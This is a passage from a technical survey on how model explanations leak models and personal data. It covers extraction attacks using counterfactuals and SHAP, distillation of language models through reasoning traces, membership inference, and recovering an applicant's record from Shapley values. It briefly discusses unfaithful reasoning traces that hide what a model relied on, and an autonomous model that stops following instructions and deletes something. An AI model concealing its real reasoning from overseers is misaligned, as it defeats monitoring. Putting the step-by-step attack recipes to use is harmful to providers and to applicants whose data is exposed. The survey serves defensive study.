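The attacker did equally well without knowing the design of the original network. For comparison, Aïvodji and colleagues trained a copy on 8,059 plain decisions, and its fidelity was 81%. Its accuracy was 76%, about the same as putting everybody in the Adult dataset in the lower income group, so it may have learned almost nothing. The experiment shows that counterfactuals are enough to make a good copy, but with such a weak baseline, it doesn't show how much they add to plain decisions.

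Fidelity rose further when the service returned three, five or seven counterfactuals per query. Giving applicants several counterfactuals to choose from, as Wachter and colleagues wanted, therefore makes the model easier to copy.

Training a copy on counterfactuals has a flaw that Wang, Qian and Miao (2022), in *DualCF*, call the decision boundary shift. A query may lie far from the original model's boundary, while its counterfactual lies just across it. The copy tends to put its boundary midway between the two. In the loan example, the refused applicant scores −1.3 and the counterfactual scores 0, so the copy would put its boundary at about −0.65 and approve many people whom the lender refuses.

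Wang and colleagues solve this by sending the counterfactual back as a new query and asking for its counterfactual. The two counterfactuals lie on opposite sides of the boundary, at about the same distance from it, and the attacker trains the copy on them instead of on the original query.

For a linear model, such a pair is enough to copy the model without training, even if the service keeps its counterfactuals away from the boundary. Suppose the lender wants a safety margin and returns counterfactuals with a score 0.5 beyond the threshold. Our applicant receives (3.92, 2.55, 2.53), submits that record, and gets back (3.41, 2.24, 3.35), which has a score of −0.5. Their midpoint, (3.66, 2.40, 2.94), is on the boundary, and their difference gives the direction of the weights.

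On five datasets, two of them artificial, DualCF or a variant of it produced the best copies with few queries. Its lead shrank with more queries, because many plain predictions are also enough to train a good copy. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024) also addresses the shift and analyzes theoretically how well counterfactuals can approximate a curved boundary.

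### Exact copies of trees and linear models

A trained copy can agree with the original on every test case and still differ elsewhere. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, recover decision trees exactly, and their method also shows when the copy is complete. Suppose the lender approves applicants whose debt is at most 3 and whose income is above 2, with both features running from 0 to 10. The attack goes as follows:

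1. Submit the centre of the whole range, with income 5 and debt 5. The lender refuses, and the nearest counterfactual has debt 3. Cut the range in two at debt 3.
2. Submit the centre of the part with higher debt, (5, 6.5). The lender refuses, and this part contains no counterfactual, so the answer is "refused" throughout.
3. Submit the centre of the part with lower debt, (5, 1.5). The lender approves, and the nearest counterfactual in this part has income 2. Cut again at income 2.
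4. Submit the centres of the two new parts, (1, 1.5) and (6, 1.5). Neither part contains a counterfactual, so the first is "refused" throughout and the second "approved".

The attacker recovers the whole tree with five requests. But the attack assumes an oracle, an ideal service that always finds the nearest counterfactual inside whatever region the attacker specifies. If the attacker couldn't restrict the search to a region, step 3 would fail, because the nearest counterfactual to (5, 1.5) overall has a debt just above 3, and the attacker already knows about that boundary. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *CUTPURSE* that real services rarely offer such an oracle. A service that asks applicants which features they can change, and by how much, would come close to offering one.

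The number of queries can also become very large. In the worst case, the cuts form a grid, and the attacker has to examine every cell. Khouna and colleagues prove that no other method that works by dividing up the range has a better worst-case guarantee. In their experiments, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than an older exact attack on trees, which required the service to reveal the branch each input ended in. The method also recovers random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, but they tested forests only on COMPAS, a set of criminal records that they reduced to five features, three of them yes/no.

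Unlike exact attacks, attacks that train a copy of the model do not need exact counterfactuals. When Khouna and colleagues repeated the two training attacks, approximate counterfactuals from DiCE, a common software tool, produced better copies than the nearest possible counterfactuals did. They attribute this to the greater variety of DiCE's counterfactuals.

For linear models, Otto and colleagues prove how many counterfactuals an attacker needs under different measures of distance. One is enough if the measure is smooth, like straight-line distance. If the lender adds up the absolute changes instead, the attacker needs up to p + 1 for a model with p features, or four for the loan model. Some services return robust counterfactuals, which remain valid if the applicant misses the target slightly. These double the number of queries, because the attacker also needs one plain decision for each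 counterfactual. The theorems assume that the service always finds the best counterfactual and that every feature can take any value. Income roughly fits the second assumption, but the number of children does not.

Otto and colleagues also consider an attacker who can't choose the queries and has only other people's results. Suppose the attacker knows that the lender uses a linear model, and that it refused an applicant at (3, 2, 4) and approved one at (4, 5, 3). The attacker can extend the line from the approved applicant through the refused one and know that the lender would refuse everyone further along it, such as an applicant at (2.5, 0.5, 4.5). If the attacker also knows that the refused applicant's nearest counterfactual is 1.31 units away, they can conclude that the lender would refuse everyone less than 1.31 units from that applicant.

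### What LIME and SHAP add

An attacker can use LIME and SHAP explanations to choose the next query, even though they don't contain a point on the model's decision boundary. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday published an attack of this kind, AUTOLYCUS, in 2024. The attacker starts with a few records, changes the features that the explanations rank highest, submits the altered records, and repeats. The attacker then trains a copy on the model's answers. Oksuz and colleagues report a close copy of a logistic regression model for breast cancer after 100 queries. The attack didn't work on images, where LIME and SHAP scored individual pixels.

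For tabular data, LIME's explanations also include ranges of values. By default, LIME sorts each numerical feature's values into four bins, so an explanation might show that an income between £25,000 and £40,000 counted against the applicant. AUTOLYCUS tries values just outside that bin.

Magara and colleagues tested the ranking and the bin edges separately, on six datasets with five kinds of model each. They first replaced the ranking with a random choice of features. On average, fidelity was 0.16 percentage points lower with SHAP's ranking than with random features, and 0.64 points lower with LIME's, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Individual results varied widely. On a mushroom dataset, SHAP's ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points for a decision tree and lowered it by 11.2 points for logistic regression.

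The bin edges raised fidelity by 6.66 points on average, and by 40.9 points for logistic regression on a dataset that matches crops to growing conditions. But LIME's default edges are quartiles, the values that divide the explainer's reference data into four equal groups. They describe the applicants rather than the model, so an attacker with similar records can calculate them independently. In the 12 cases where edges had clearly helped, edges from the attacker's own data worked as well as the service's. For the crop data, the attacker needed only one example of each crop to calculate them.

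Magara and colleagues then built CUTPURSE, an attack that never asks for an explanation. It uses home-made bin edges, generates varied records to reach regions far from the starting ones, and searches for the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between records with opposite decisions. These are the averages over all 30 combinations of data and model:

| Attack | Choice of features | Source of bin edges | Fidelity |
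|---|---|---|---|
| Basic search | Random | None | 68.8% |
| AUTOLYCUS without bin edges | Service's ranking | None | 69.6% |
| AUTOLYCUS | Service's ranking | Service | 76.3% |
| Basic search with home-made edges | Random | Attacker's data | 76.8% |
| CUTPURSE | Random | Attacker's data | 80.1% |

In this kind of attack, a LIME or SHAP explanation therefore leaks almost no extra information, provided the attacker has suitable data. When the attacker had examples of only about a third of the classes, the service's bin edges were better in all eight cases tested, by 5.41 points on average. The experiments also gave the attacker numerical probabilities and let the copy use the same kind of model as the original. On the two categorical datasets, CUTPURSE scored an average of 2.5 points lower than AUTOLYCUS, because the order of the categories is arbitrary and bin edges mean little. Magara and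 colleagues did not test neural networks or images.

They also tested the ranking only as a guide to the next query, but the SHAP values themselves can reveal much more. Each Shapley value in the loan model is a feature's weight times its distance from the average. Anyone who sees the explanations of two applicants can therefore find the weight of every feature in which they differ, by dividing the difference in its Shapley values by the difference in the feature itself. Two SHAP explanations can thus reveal a linear model's weights, even if their rankings are useless for guiding a search.

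### Defences

Limits on the number of queries protect complex models better than simple ones. A limit of 100 queries per customer would defeat MEGEX, but it would only weaken the attack by Aïvodji and colleagues, which reached 89% fidelity on Adult with 100 queries. With ten accounts, that attacker would have 1,000 queries. Even a limit of one query would not protect the loan model. Some providers could also look for suspicious patterns of queries, but Aïvodji and colleagues note that their attacker can choose all the queries in advance. Such a small batch looks much like ordinary use, especially if the attacker spreads it over several accounts. Identity checks would make extra accounts harder to open, and a lender can carry them out more easily than an anonymous online service can.

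Adding noise to explanations often protects a model less than one might expect. The loan model's gradient is the same for every applicant, so a rival can average it over many queries. If the lender adds noise with a typical size of 0.1 to each weight, the average of 100 answers is off by only about 0.01. Smoothing the gradients with SmoothGrad made practically no difference to the copies that Milli and colleagues trained. In another attack, described by Oksuz and colleagues, deliberately distorting an image classifier's explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 points. Processing the gradients weakened MEGEX on CIFAR-10, but not on two easier datasets. A provider therefore has to test a given kind of noise against each attack, and against an attacker who averages many answers.

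Differential privacy is a more formal way of adding noise that limits how much any single person's record can affect a system's output. Ezzeddine and colleagues built it into a program that generates counterfactuals. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the fidelity of the resulting copies fell towards the level of an attack without counterfactuals, and the explanations remained somewhat useful to users. This is the most encouraging result among these defences, but the formal guarantee covers only people's records. A model can satisfy differential privacy and still be easy to copy, so the drop in fidelity is only an experimental finding. The noise can also harm applicants, because someone who follows an inexact counterfactual might pay off £10,000 of debt and be refused again.

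A provider can also reveal less in its explanations. Withholding LIME's bin edges reduced AUTOLYCUS's fidelity on the crop data from 80.4% to 39.5% for logistic regression, but CUTPURSE reached 91.6% on the same task without them. If distance is measured by the sum of absolute changes, copying a linear model takes p + 1 counterfactuals instead of one, so the loan model takes four queries to copy instead of one.

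*Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) instead proposes that the provider hide a statistical mark in its counterfactuals, with the aim of recognising a model trained on them. The mark leaves the quality of the explanations largely intact. It could help in a dispute with a competitor who sells access to the copy. But Aïvodji and colleagues note that watermarks in general don't work against an attacker who uses the copy only in private, because the provider can't test it.

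## Reasoning traces and the copying of language models

Companies copy language models by distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the dispute is about companies that distil someone else's model without permission. Step-by-step reasoning traces are the most sought-after outputs.

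### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, give the quantity that the student's training minimises:

L = −Σᵢ Σₜ log P(rᵢ,ₜ | qᵢ, rᵢ,₁ … rᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

Here qᵢ is a question, and rᵢ,ₜ is the t-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the teacher's response to it. P is the probability the student assigns to that token, given the question and the tokens before it. Lowering L makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

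Suppose the question is what six pens cost at £3 each, with £2 off orders of five or more. The answer alone, £16, gives the student model only a token or two to learn from, and the student has to get from the question to the answer in a single step. A trace such as "6 × 3 = 18, six is at least five, 18 − 2 = 16" splits the calculation into smaller steps, each easy to predict from the previous ones. The student also learns to write out such steps on new questions.

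Ma and colleagues measured the difference with a teacher of 7 billion parameters and three smaller students. Each student trained on the teacher's original traces, on traces that another model had rewritten to make them less useful for training, or on final answers alone. These are the students' scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MATH, a harder set:

| Student | Test | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
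|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH | 8.2% | 5.3% | 6.5% |

The answers-only scores probably understate how much a student model learns from answers, because training on answers without reasoning can also disrupt the student's ability to work through problems step by step. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that a Qwen model's score on a maths test fell from 71.2% to 61.0% after training on a stronger model's answers.

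### A trace as an explanation

A reasoning trace is meant to explain how the model reached its answer. SHAP and LIME compute their explanations from outside the model, whereas a language model generates the trace itself and uses it as input for the text that follows. The trace can therefore be part of the calculation, though not necessarily all of it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a path from the question through the trace to the answer. When a trace is unfaithful, the model takes a shortcut from question to answer, and the trace may sound plausible without affecting the answer.

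Such shortcuts are common. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added a hint to the question, and models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their traces. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and compared when each model internally settled on an answer with when its trace reached that answer. In the most common mismatch, the model kept writing out reasoning steps after it had settled on its answer.

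Some evidence also suggests that traces can be faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than models without that training, although the study used only one kind of hint. Traces also tend to be more faithful when a model needs the written steps to solve the problem. A faithful trace can still contain mistakes, and finding them is one reason people want to read traces.

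An auditor needs a model's reasoning trace to be faithful, but someone copying the model does not. A made-up trace can still be good training data for the copy, which is a serious problem for defences that keep the real trace secret.

### The copying campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of copying its model, Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Only part of this traffic was after reasoning:

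- MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, about four fifths of the total. Its targets were coding and the use of software tools.
- Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million. It wanted coding, data analysis, computer vision and tool use as well as reasoning, and only in a later phase did it try to reconstruct Claude's traces.
- DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000, less than 1% of the total. It collected step-by-step reasoning as training data, but it also used Claude to grade answers and to write censorship-safe replies to politically sensitive questions.

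The two campaigns that sought reasoning traces made up about a fifth of the exchanges, and Moonshot used much of its share for other purposes. Hiding the traces could not have prevented most of this copying, because it targeted code and tool commands, which a company can't hide from the customers who pay for them.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns with "high confidence" from IP addresses, account metadata and tips from other companies. It is an interested party and used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. DeepSeek's researchers had rebutted earlier allegations that they trained on other laboratories' outputs.

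A later campaign against OpenAI directly targeted its models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July 2026. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July. These figures count prompts that fitted a pattern, so they don't show how many succeeded. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but published no technical evidence for this.

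### Rewriting traces

A provider can leave the trace visible but make it poor training data for other models. Ma and colleagues tested this by having a second model rewrite each trace while keeping the final answer. They used an automated search to find the best instruction for the second model, which was to use esoteric, densely technical language that a non-specialist would struggle to follow. Rewriting raised the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.8% to 91.6%, because the second model corrected some of the teacher's mistakes.

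Much of the effect depends on having a strong rewriter, here a model with about 120 billion parameters. The Llama-3.2-3B student scored 8.6% on GSM8K with that rewriter, but 30.2% when the rewriter was the same size as the teacher. Telling the teacher itself to write obscurely hardly hurt the students. When the copier paraphrased the rewritten traces before training, students did even worse than when trained on the rewritten traces directly.

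Rewriting can also plant a watermark. Ma and colleagues put a secret phrase into 10% of the traces, so that a student trained on them would complete the phrase when given its beginning. With five test queries, they detected the watermark in all 100 trials on one student, with no false alarms. On a smaller student, the detection rate was 55% with five queries and 99% with twenty. As with watermarked counterfactuals, the provider must be able to query the suspected copy.

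An older defence, antidistillation sampling, alters the teacher's choice of each token so that models trained on its text learn poorly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that this method can make the reasoning trace for an English question switch into another language halfway through and still end with the right answer. A provider that checks only the answers would miss this damage.

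Most tests of these defences stop when distillation stops, but a real copier would probably keep training. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts each problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. They tried three strengths of antidistillation sampling, which cut the teacher's score by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three harmed the student at first. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings had almost caught up with a student trained on clean traces, and they beat a student trained with reinforcement learning alone. The damage from the strongest setting lasted, but that setting made the teacher too weak for any provider to sell.

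Even an unreliable student can benefit from this second stage. If it solves a problem once in 20 attempts on average, it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64, and reinforcement learning can build on that success. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation is particularly good at producing these occasional successes, while reinforcement learning makes them frequent.

Their main experiments don't include the rewriting method, which Ma and colleagues tested mainly with ordinary distillation. The drop from 74.9% to 13.6% is therefore impressive but provisional. Relying on the method against a company that can afford reinforcement learning would be unwise, at least in maths and coding, where a program can check the answers.

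### Summarising and hiding traces

The large American providers mostly show users a summary of the reasoning and keep the full trace to themselves. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, defends this practice with an experiment. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trained two copies of the same student on coding and defensive security work by one of its most capable models. One copy received summaries of the reasoning and the other received the exact traces. Both then had a light round of reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known software flaws, and on a second security test, SEC-bench Pro:

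| Test | Stage of training | Tokens allowed for reasoning | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | About 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

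Exact traces worked better when the student model had plenty of room to reason, but worse on ExploitBench when it had little. OpenAI's safety argument relies on the first result. Although the traces came from authorised, defensive work, they taught skills that carried over to attacking software. A copied model may also lack the original's safeguards against misuse.

Other evidence suggests that summaries reveal much more than this. Zhang and colleagues showed in March 2026 that a copier does not need the real traces. They trained student models on invented traces, which another model had written to fit the visible output of GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model. A Llama student scored 52.4% on a maths test after this training, compared with 16.4% after training on the summaries and answers alone. Some of that gain may have come from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model used to prepare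 the model that wrote the traces. A second comparison isolates GPT-5.4 mini's contribution better. A Qwen student scored 31.6% on a set of science and maths problems after training on invented traces, and 19.7% after training on the traces of the weaker open model that had helped to produce them.

Javaheri and colleagues reached a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. After reinforcement learning, student models that had learned from reconstructed traces did about as well as those that had learned from the real ones.

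This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding, but OpenAI trained its student on the summaries as they stood, while the other two groups first turned them into full-length reasoning. OpenAI therefore did not measure how much a determined copier could get out of a summary. However, Javaheri and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on students of up to 3 billion parameters, and only for maths. Exact traces may well be more useful on long security tasks, where a summary has to leave out far more.

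Removing the summaries as well might not help much. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on DeepSeek-R1, whose real traces are public. The invented traces overlapped with the real ones by 52.8% with summaries and 49.0% without them. They caution that this measure understates how much summaries improve the coherence of the invented steps.

Providers have become much better at keeping the exact reasoning traces secret. In OpenAI's internal tests, six AI models acted as attackers and adapted to the target's replies. Their attempts to extract reasoning from earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For the question in progress, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both the model and its protections differ between the two versions, so the drop can't be attributed to any single measure. Anthropic's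 *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that its new methods have cut the amount of data distillers collect by around 90% to 99%.

OpenAI's figures measure the theft of exact traces, so they don't cover copiers who invent traces from ordinary answers. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that providers have to look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a single request for a proof looks the same whether it comes from a mathematician or a copier. This is hard when the requests come from thousands of accounts, but OpenAI already links related accounts and, as 日本時事新聞 reports, acts against thousands to tens of thousands of them a week.

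### What readers of traces lose

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for the reasoning and need to see it. When a model works on its own for hours, the trace often gives the first sign that it has stopped following instructions, and a user who can't read it may not notice until the model has deleted something. The evidence on faithfulness weakens this argument, because a clean trace doesn't prove that the model is following instructions. But a trace that describes a bad plan is still a useful warning.

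The new protections also create problems for developers whose software shortens or edits an earlier part of a conversation, because OpenAI's service now discards the reasoning that followed. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can make the answer worse. Anthropic puts its rate of wrongly blocked requests below 0.1%, while OpenAI's document gives no such rate.

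Summaries can protect users by leaving out passwords and other secrets that a model repeats in its private reasoning. But a summary may also omit the step where the model went wrong, and an outside researcher has no way to tell. Researchers can still study full traces from open-weight models, but what they learn may not apply to the leading closed models.

For anyone looking for errors, rewriting a reasoning trace is arguably worse than hiding it, because readers can see that a hidden trace is missing but may take a rewritten one for a complete record. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, an AI judge rated the rewritten traces nearly as readable as the originals (3.73 against 3.96 out of 5), even though the instruction was to obscure them. The corrections that raised the teacher's accuracy also remove the mistakes that an auditor would want to find. A provider could give auditors the full traces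 and everyone else a summary, but the auditors would then need a way to check that nobody had rewritten their copy.

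## Recovering personal data from explanations

A reasoning trace can repeat a user's password in plain text. Numerical explanations leak personal data less visibly. When a lender uses a model to assess loan applications, for example, the explanations can expose past borrowers whose records were used to train it, or a refused applicant whose record may not have been in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues treat these cases separately because a defence that protects past borrowers may not protect the applicant.

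### Working out who was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker who already has someone's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju, 2024) gives the example of a model that recommends treatments for one disease. Anyone who can tell that a patient's record was used to train it learns that the patient has the disease.

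These attacks work because many models fit their training records better than new ones. The usual attack computes the model's loss on a record and guesses "member" if the loss is low, but this requires the correct label and the model's probabilities. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, used the spread of the explanation's scores instead:

Var(φ) = Σᵢ (φᵢ − φ̄)²

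Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, and φ̄ is the average score. The attacker guesses "member" if the variance is below a threshold. This should work because training pushes the model's decision boundary away from the training records. Far from the boundary the model is confident, so small changes to the input hardly affect its answer and all the gradients are close to zero. New records are more often near the boundary, where gradients are larger and more spread out.

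Suppose the lender returns the gradient of the approval probability p, which is the list of weights multiplied by p(1 − p). An applicant exactly on the boundary receives (0.125, 0.075, −0.200), with a variance of 0.061. An applicant with a 98% chance of approval receives about (0.010, 0.006, −0.016), with a variance of 0.0004. This low variance doesn't show that the second applicant was in the training data, because the loan model has too few weights to memorise the borrowers it was trained on. In a large, overfitted network, a variance that low would be some evidence that the applicant was in the training data.

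The attack of Shokri and colleagues worked on shopping records with 600 features and on Texas hospital records with 6,170. Both models had overfitted badly, with accuracies of 100% and 98% on their training data but only 75% and 52% on new data. On the Adult census data and diabetic patients' records, where the models had hardly overfitted, the attack did no better than guessing. It also failed on two sets of photographs, because the variance differs so much from one image to the next. In tests on artificial data, variance was almost unrelated to membership below about 100 features. By this measure, a hospital with thousands of diagnosis codes is at greater risk than a lender with 20 questions on a form.

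The explanations added little for an attacker who had better information. When Shokri and colleagues combined the loss, the predictions and the explanation, the attack did no better than with the strongest of the three alone. Gradient explanations are therefore most useful to an attacker when the service otherwise returns only a label.

Other explanations leak training data much more directly. Some methods explain a decision by showing the training records that influenced it most. When the model is queried on a record from its training set, the explanation often includes that same record. Shokri and colleagues used repeated queries to reconstruct almost an entire training set when the data had many features. Minorities were at particular risk because unusual records tend to have more influence. Publishing a global surrogate can also create a privacy risk. Oksuz and colleagues cite a study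 by Naretto and colleagues in which surrogates could reveal more than the original model did about which records were in the training set.

### Measuring the distance to a counterfactual

If training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records, those records should need bigger changes than others to get a different decision. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) describes an attack based on this idea that needs only one counterfactual and doesn't need the record's correct label. The attacker measures the distance between the record and its counterfactual, and guesses that the record was in the training data if the distance exceeds a threshold.

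Some applicants would be far from any lender's boundary, so a second version of the attack adjusts for this. The attacker trains several shadow models, imitations trained on similar data, and uses each to generate a counterfactual for the same person. The distances from the person to these counterfactuals estimate what to expect if the person was not in the training data. The attacker then checks whether the distance for the real model is unusual compared with these.

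Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this second version with three ways of finding counterfactuals. The table gives the AUC, for which 0.5 is chance, and the share of members the attack caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of non-members:

| Data | Counterfactual method | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Gradient search | 0.499 | 1.58% |
| Adult | Random search | 0.510 | 0.95% |
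| Adult | Generative model | 0.507 | 1.34% |
| Home equity loans | Gradient search | 0.583 | 1.35% |
| Home equity loans | Random search | 0.503 | 3.72% |
| Home equity loans | Generative model | 0.679 | 5.13% |
| Diabetes | Gradient search | 0.505 | 1.13% |
| Diabetes | Random search | 0.505 | 1.59% |

The generative model found no counterfactuals for the diabetes data. Its result on the home equity loans is the best in the table, but the researchers had to reverse the test and guess "member" when the distance was unusually short, which contradicts the original reasoning. They suggest that generative models tend to produce records resembling their training data, so members' counterfactuals are close to them. A real attacker would have to work out which version of the test to use, perhaps by trying both on the shadow models.

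Elsewhere the attack was mostly close to chance. It did much better on artificial data with thousands of features, where it beat attacks that used the model's loss. An experiment on brain recordings by Ezzeddine and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that counterfactuals themselves help the attack. Oksuz and colleagues report that adding counterfactuals raised the accuracy of their membership attack from 58% to 77%.

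### Why low false-positive rates matter

An attacker can guess only in the most certain cases, so an attack that fails on nearly everyone can still violate some members' privacy. With random search on the home equity loans, the AUC was 0.503, barely better than chance, but the attack caught 3.72% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members.

Even a 1% false-positive rate can be too high. At that rate, the best attack in the table catches 5.13% of members. If half of the people checked are members, about 84% of those flagged are members. But if only 100 of 10,000 people checked are members, the attack flags about five members and 99 non-members. Experiments usually use equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes an attack look more reliable than it would be on a long list with few members. Researchers therefore increasingly report results at a false-positive rate of 0.1%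 as well.

Huang and colleagues improved the variance attack. For each target image, the attacker trains some shadow models with the image and others without it, then compares the variance of the real explanation with the variances from each group. On CIFAR-10, using one gradient-based explanation method, the new attack identified 2.5% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, whereas the simple threshold identified 0.12%. The AUC rose only from 0.56 to 0.61 because it averages over all false-positive rates, which hides most of the twentyfold improvement at the low rate. The new attack also shows that Shokri and colleagues failed on photographs because their attack was weak, not because images are safe.

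Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Please Tell Me More*, used the explanation as a guide to further queries. As Oksuz and colleagues describe it, the attack has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of an image by their importance in the explanation.
2. Alter more and more of the most important pixels, or of the least important ones.
3. Record how the model's confidence changes.
4. Use a second classifier to decide whether the pattern looks like that of a training image.

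On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the attack's AUC was between about 0.915 and 0.931 across seven explanation methods. The attack identified 2.2–3.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The seven methods included SmoothGrad, though Shokri and colleagues had been unable to infer membership from its explanations.

The version without explanations divided each image into segments and altered those instead, and it also beat the older attacks. Much of the improvement therefore came from sending many altered copies of the image, so a provider that stopped releasing explanations would weaken the attack but not stop it.

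### Working back from a letter to the applicant

Someone who steals the refused applicant's letter has an easier task. In the loan model, each Shapley value is φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight, xᵢ is the applicant's value and μᵢ is the average. The thief rearranges this:

xᵢ = μᵢ + φᵢ / wᵢ

As in model extraction, two applications with invented details reveal the weights. If incomes of 5 and 6 bring income shares of 0.5 and 1.0, the weight is 0.5, and the average is then 5 − 0.5/0.5 = 4. Once the thief has done this for every feature, the stolen shares (−0.5, −0.9, −0.8) give the applicant's record:

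- Income: 4 + (−0.5)/0.5 = 3, or £30,000
- Years in the job: 5 + (−0.9)/0.3 = 2
- Debt: 3 + (−0.8)/(−0.8) = 4, or £40,000

The letter never stated any of these figures, and the applicant's record was not in the training data.

Rounding helps only a little. If the lender rounds each share to one decimal place, the thief's estimate of income is off by at most £1,000 and the estimate of time in the job by at most two months. Rounding causes the smallest errors for features with large weights, so the facts that most affect the model's output are also the easiest to recover. The formula would not work on a letter that lists only the main reasons, without numbers.

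Toma and Kikuchi proved that this recovery is exact for linear regression when the Shapley values are exact. Oksuz and colleagues tested other models on census, bank marketing and credit card data, and report that their results varied with the model and the search procedure.

Luo and colleagues showed that the attack also works on commercial explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. These services usually return approximate Shapley values for nonlinear models, so the attacker has no simple formula for recovering the inputs. Instead, the attacker submits many records of their own, learns how the explanations relate to the inputs, and applies this to another customer's report. Neural networks were generally the most vulnerable models. As in the loan example, important features were easier to recover than unimportant ones. The researchers also tested an attacker who had no data resembling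 the customers'.

### Rebuilding images and inferring race or sex

A saliency map preserves the layout of the image it explains. *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhao et al., 2021) uses this to reconstruct private images. Earlier attacks usually needed access to the model's parameters or background knowledge such as a blurred copy of the image. In this attack, the attacker collects other images, obtains the model's prediction and saliency map for each, and trains a neural network to reconstruct the image from them. The attacker then gives the network a prediction and saliency map made from someone else's image, taken from a hacked database or a social media post.

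Oksuz and colleagues report that adding the map gave better reconstructions than the prediction alone, both in similarity to the original and in whether a classifier could still recognise the content. A network that kept the map's two-dimensional layout did better than one that flattened it into a list, and supplying maps for several classes improved the results further. Maps estimated by the attacker could also help, so withholding the real ones offers only partial protection. Similarity scores don't measure the privacy harm well, because a blurry reconstruction of a face may still identify someone and a sharp one may get only the background right.

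Some attackers want only one fact, such as a person's race or sex. If a linear model uses sex as a yes/no input, the Shapley value for that input can take only two values, so it reveals the person's sex. Duddu and Boutet, in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, also tested models that had never received the sensitive attribute. The attacker trains a classifier on explanations for people whose race or sex is known, then applies it to the explanation for someone whose race or sex is unknown.

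Explanations can reveal a person's race or sex even when the model doesn't use either, because other features can be correlated with them. For example, if women in the lender's data have typically spent less time in their current jobs, the share of the explanation assigned to years in the job carries some information about sex. Duddu and Boutet tested four datasets and four types of model, and found that they could infer the attribute better from explanations than from predictions. Using both together did not help. But an attacker who already has the person's full record could look for such patterns without any explanation, so the added risk is greatest when the explanation reaches someone who has not seen the record.

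### Recovering a prompt from activations

Interpretability tools for language models often start from activations, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each layer for each token of text. Two papers from 2025 show that activations are not anonymous, though companies have been tempted to treat them that way because the numbers look nothing like text.

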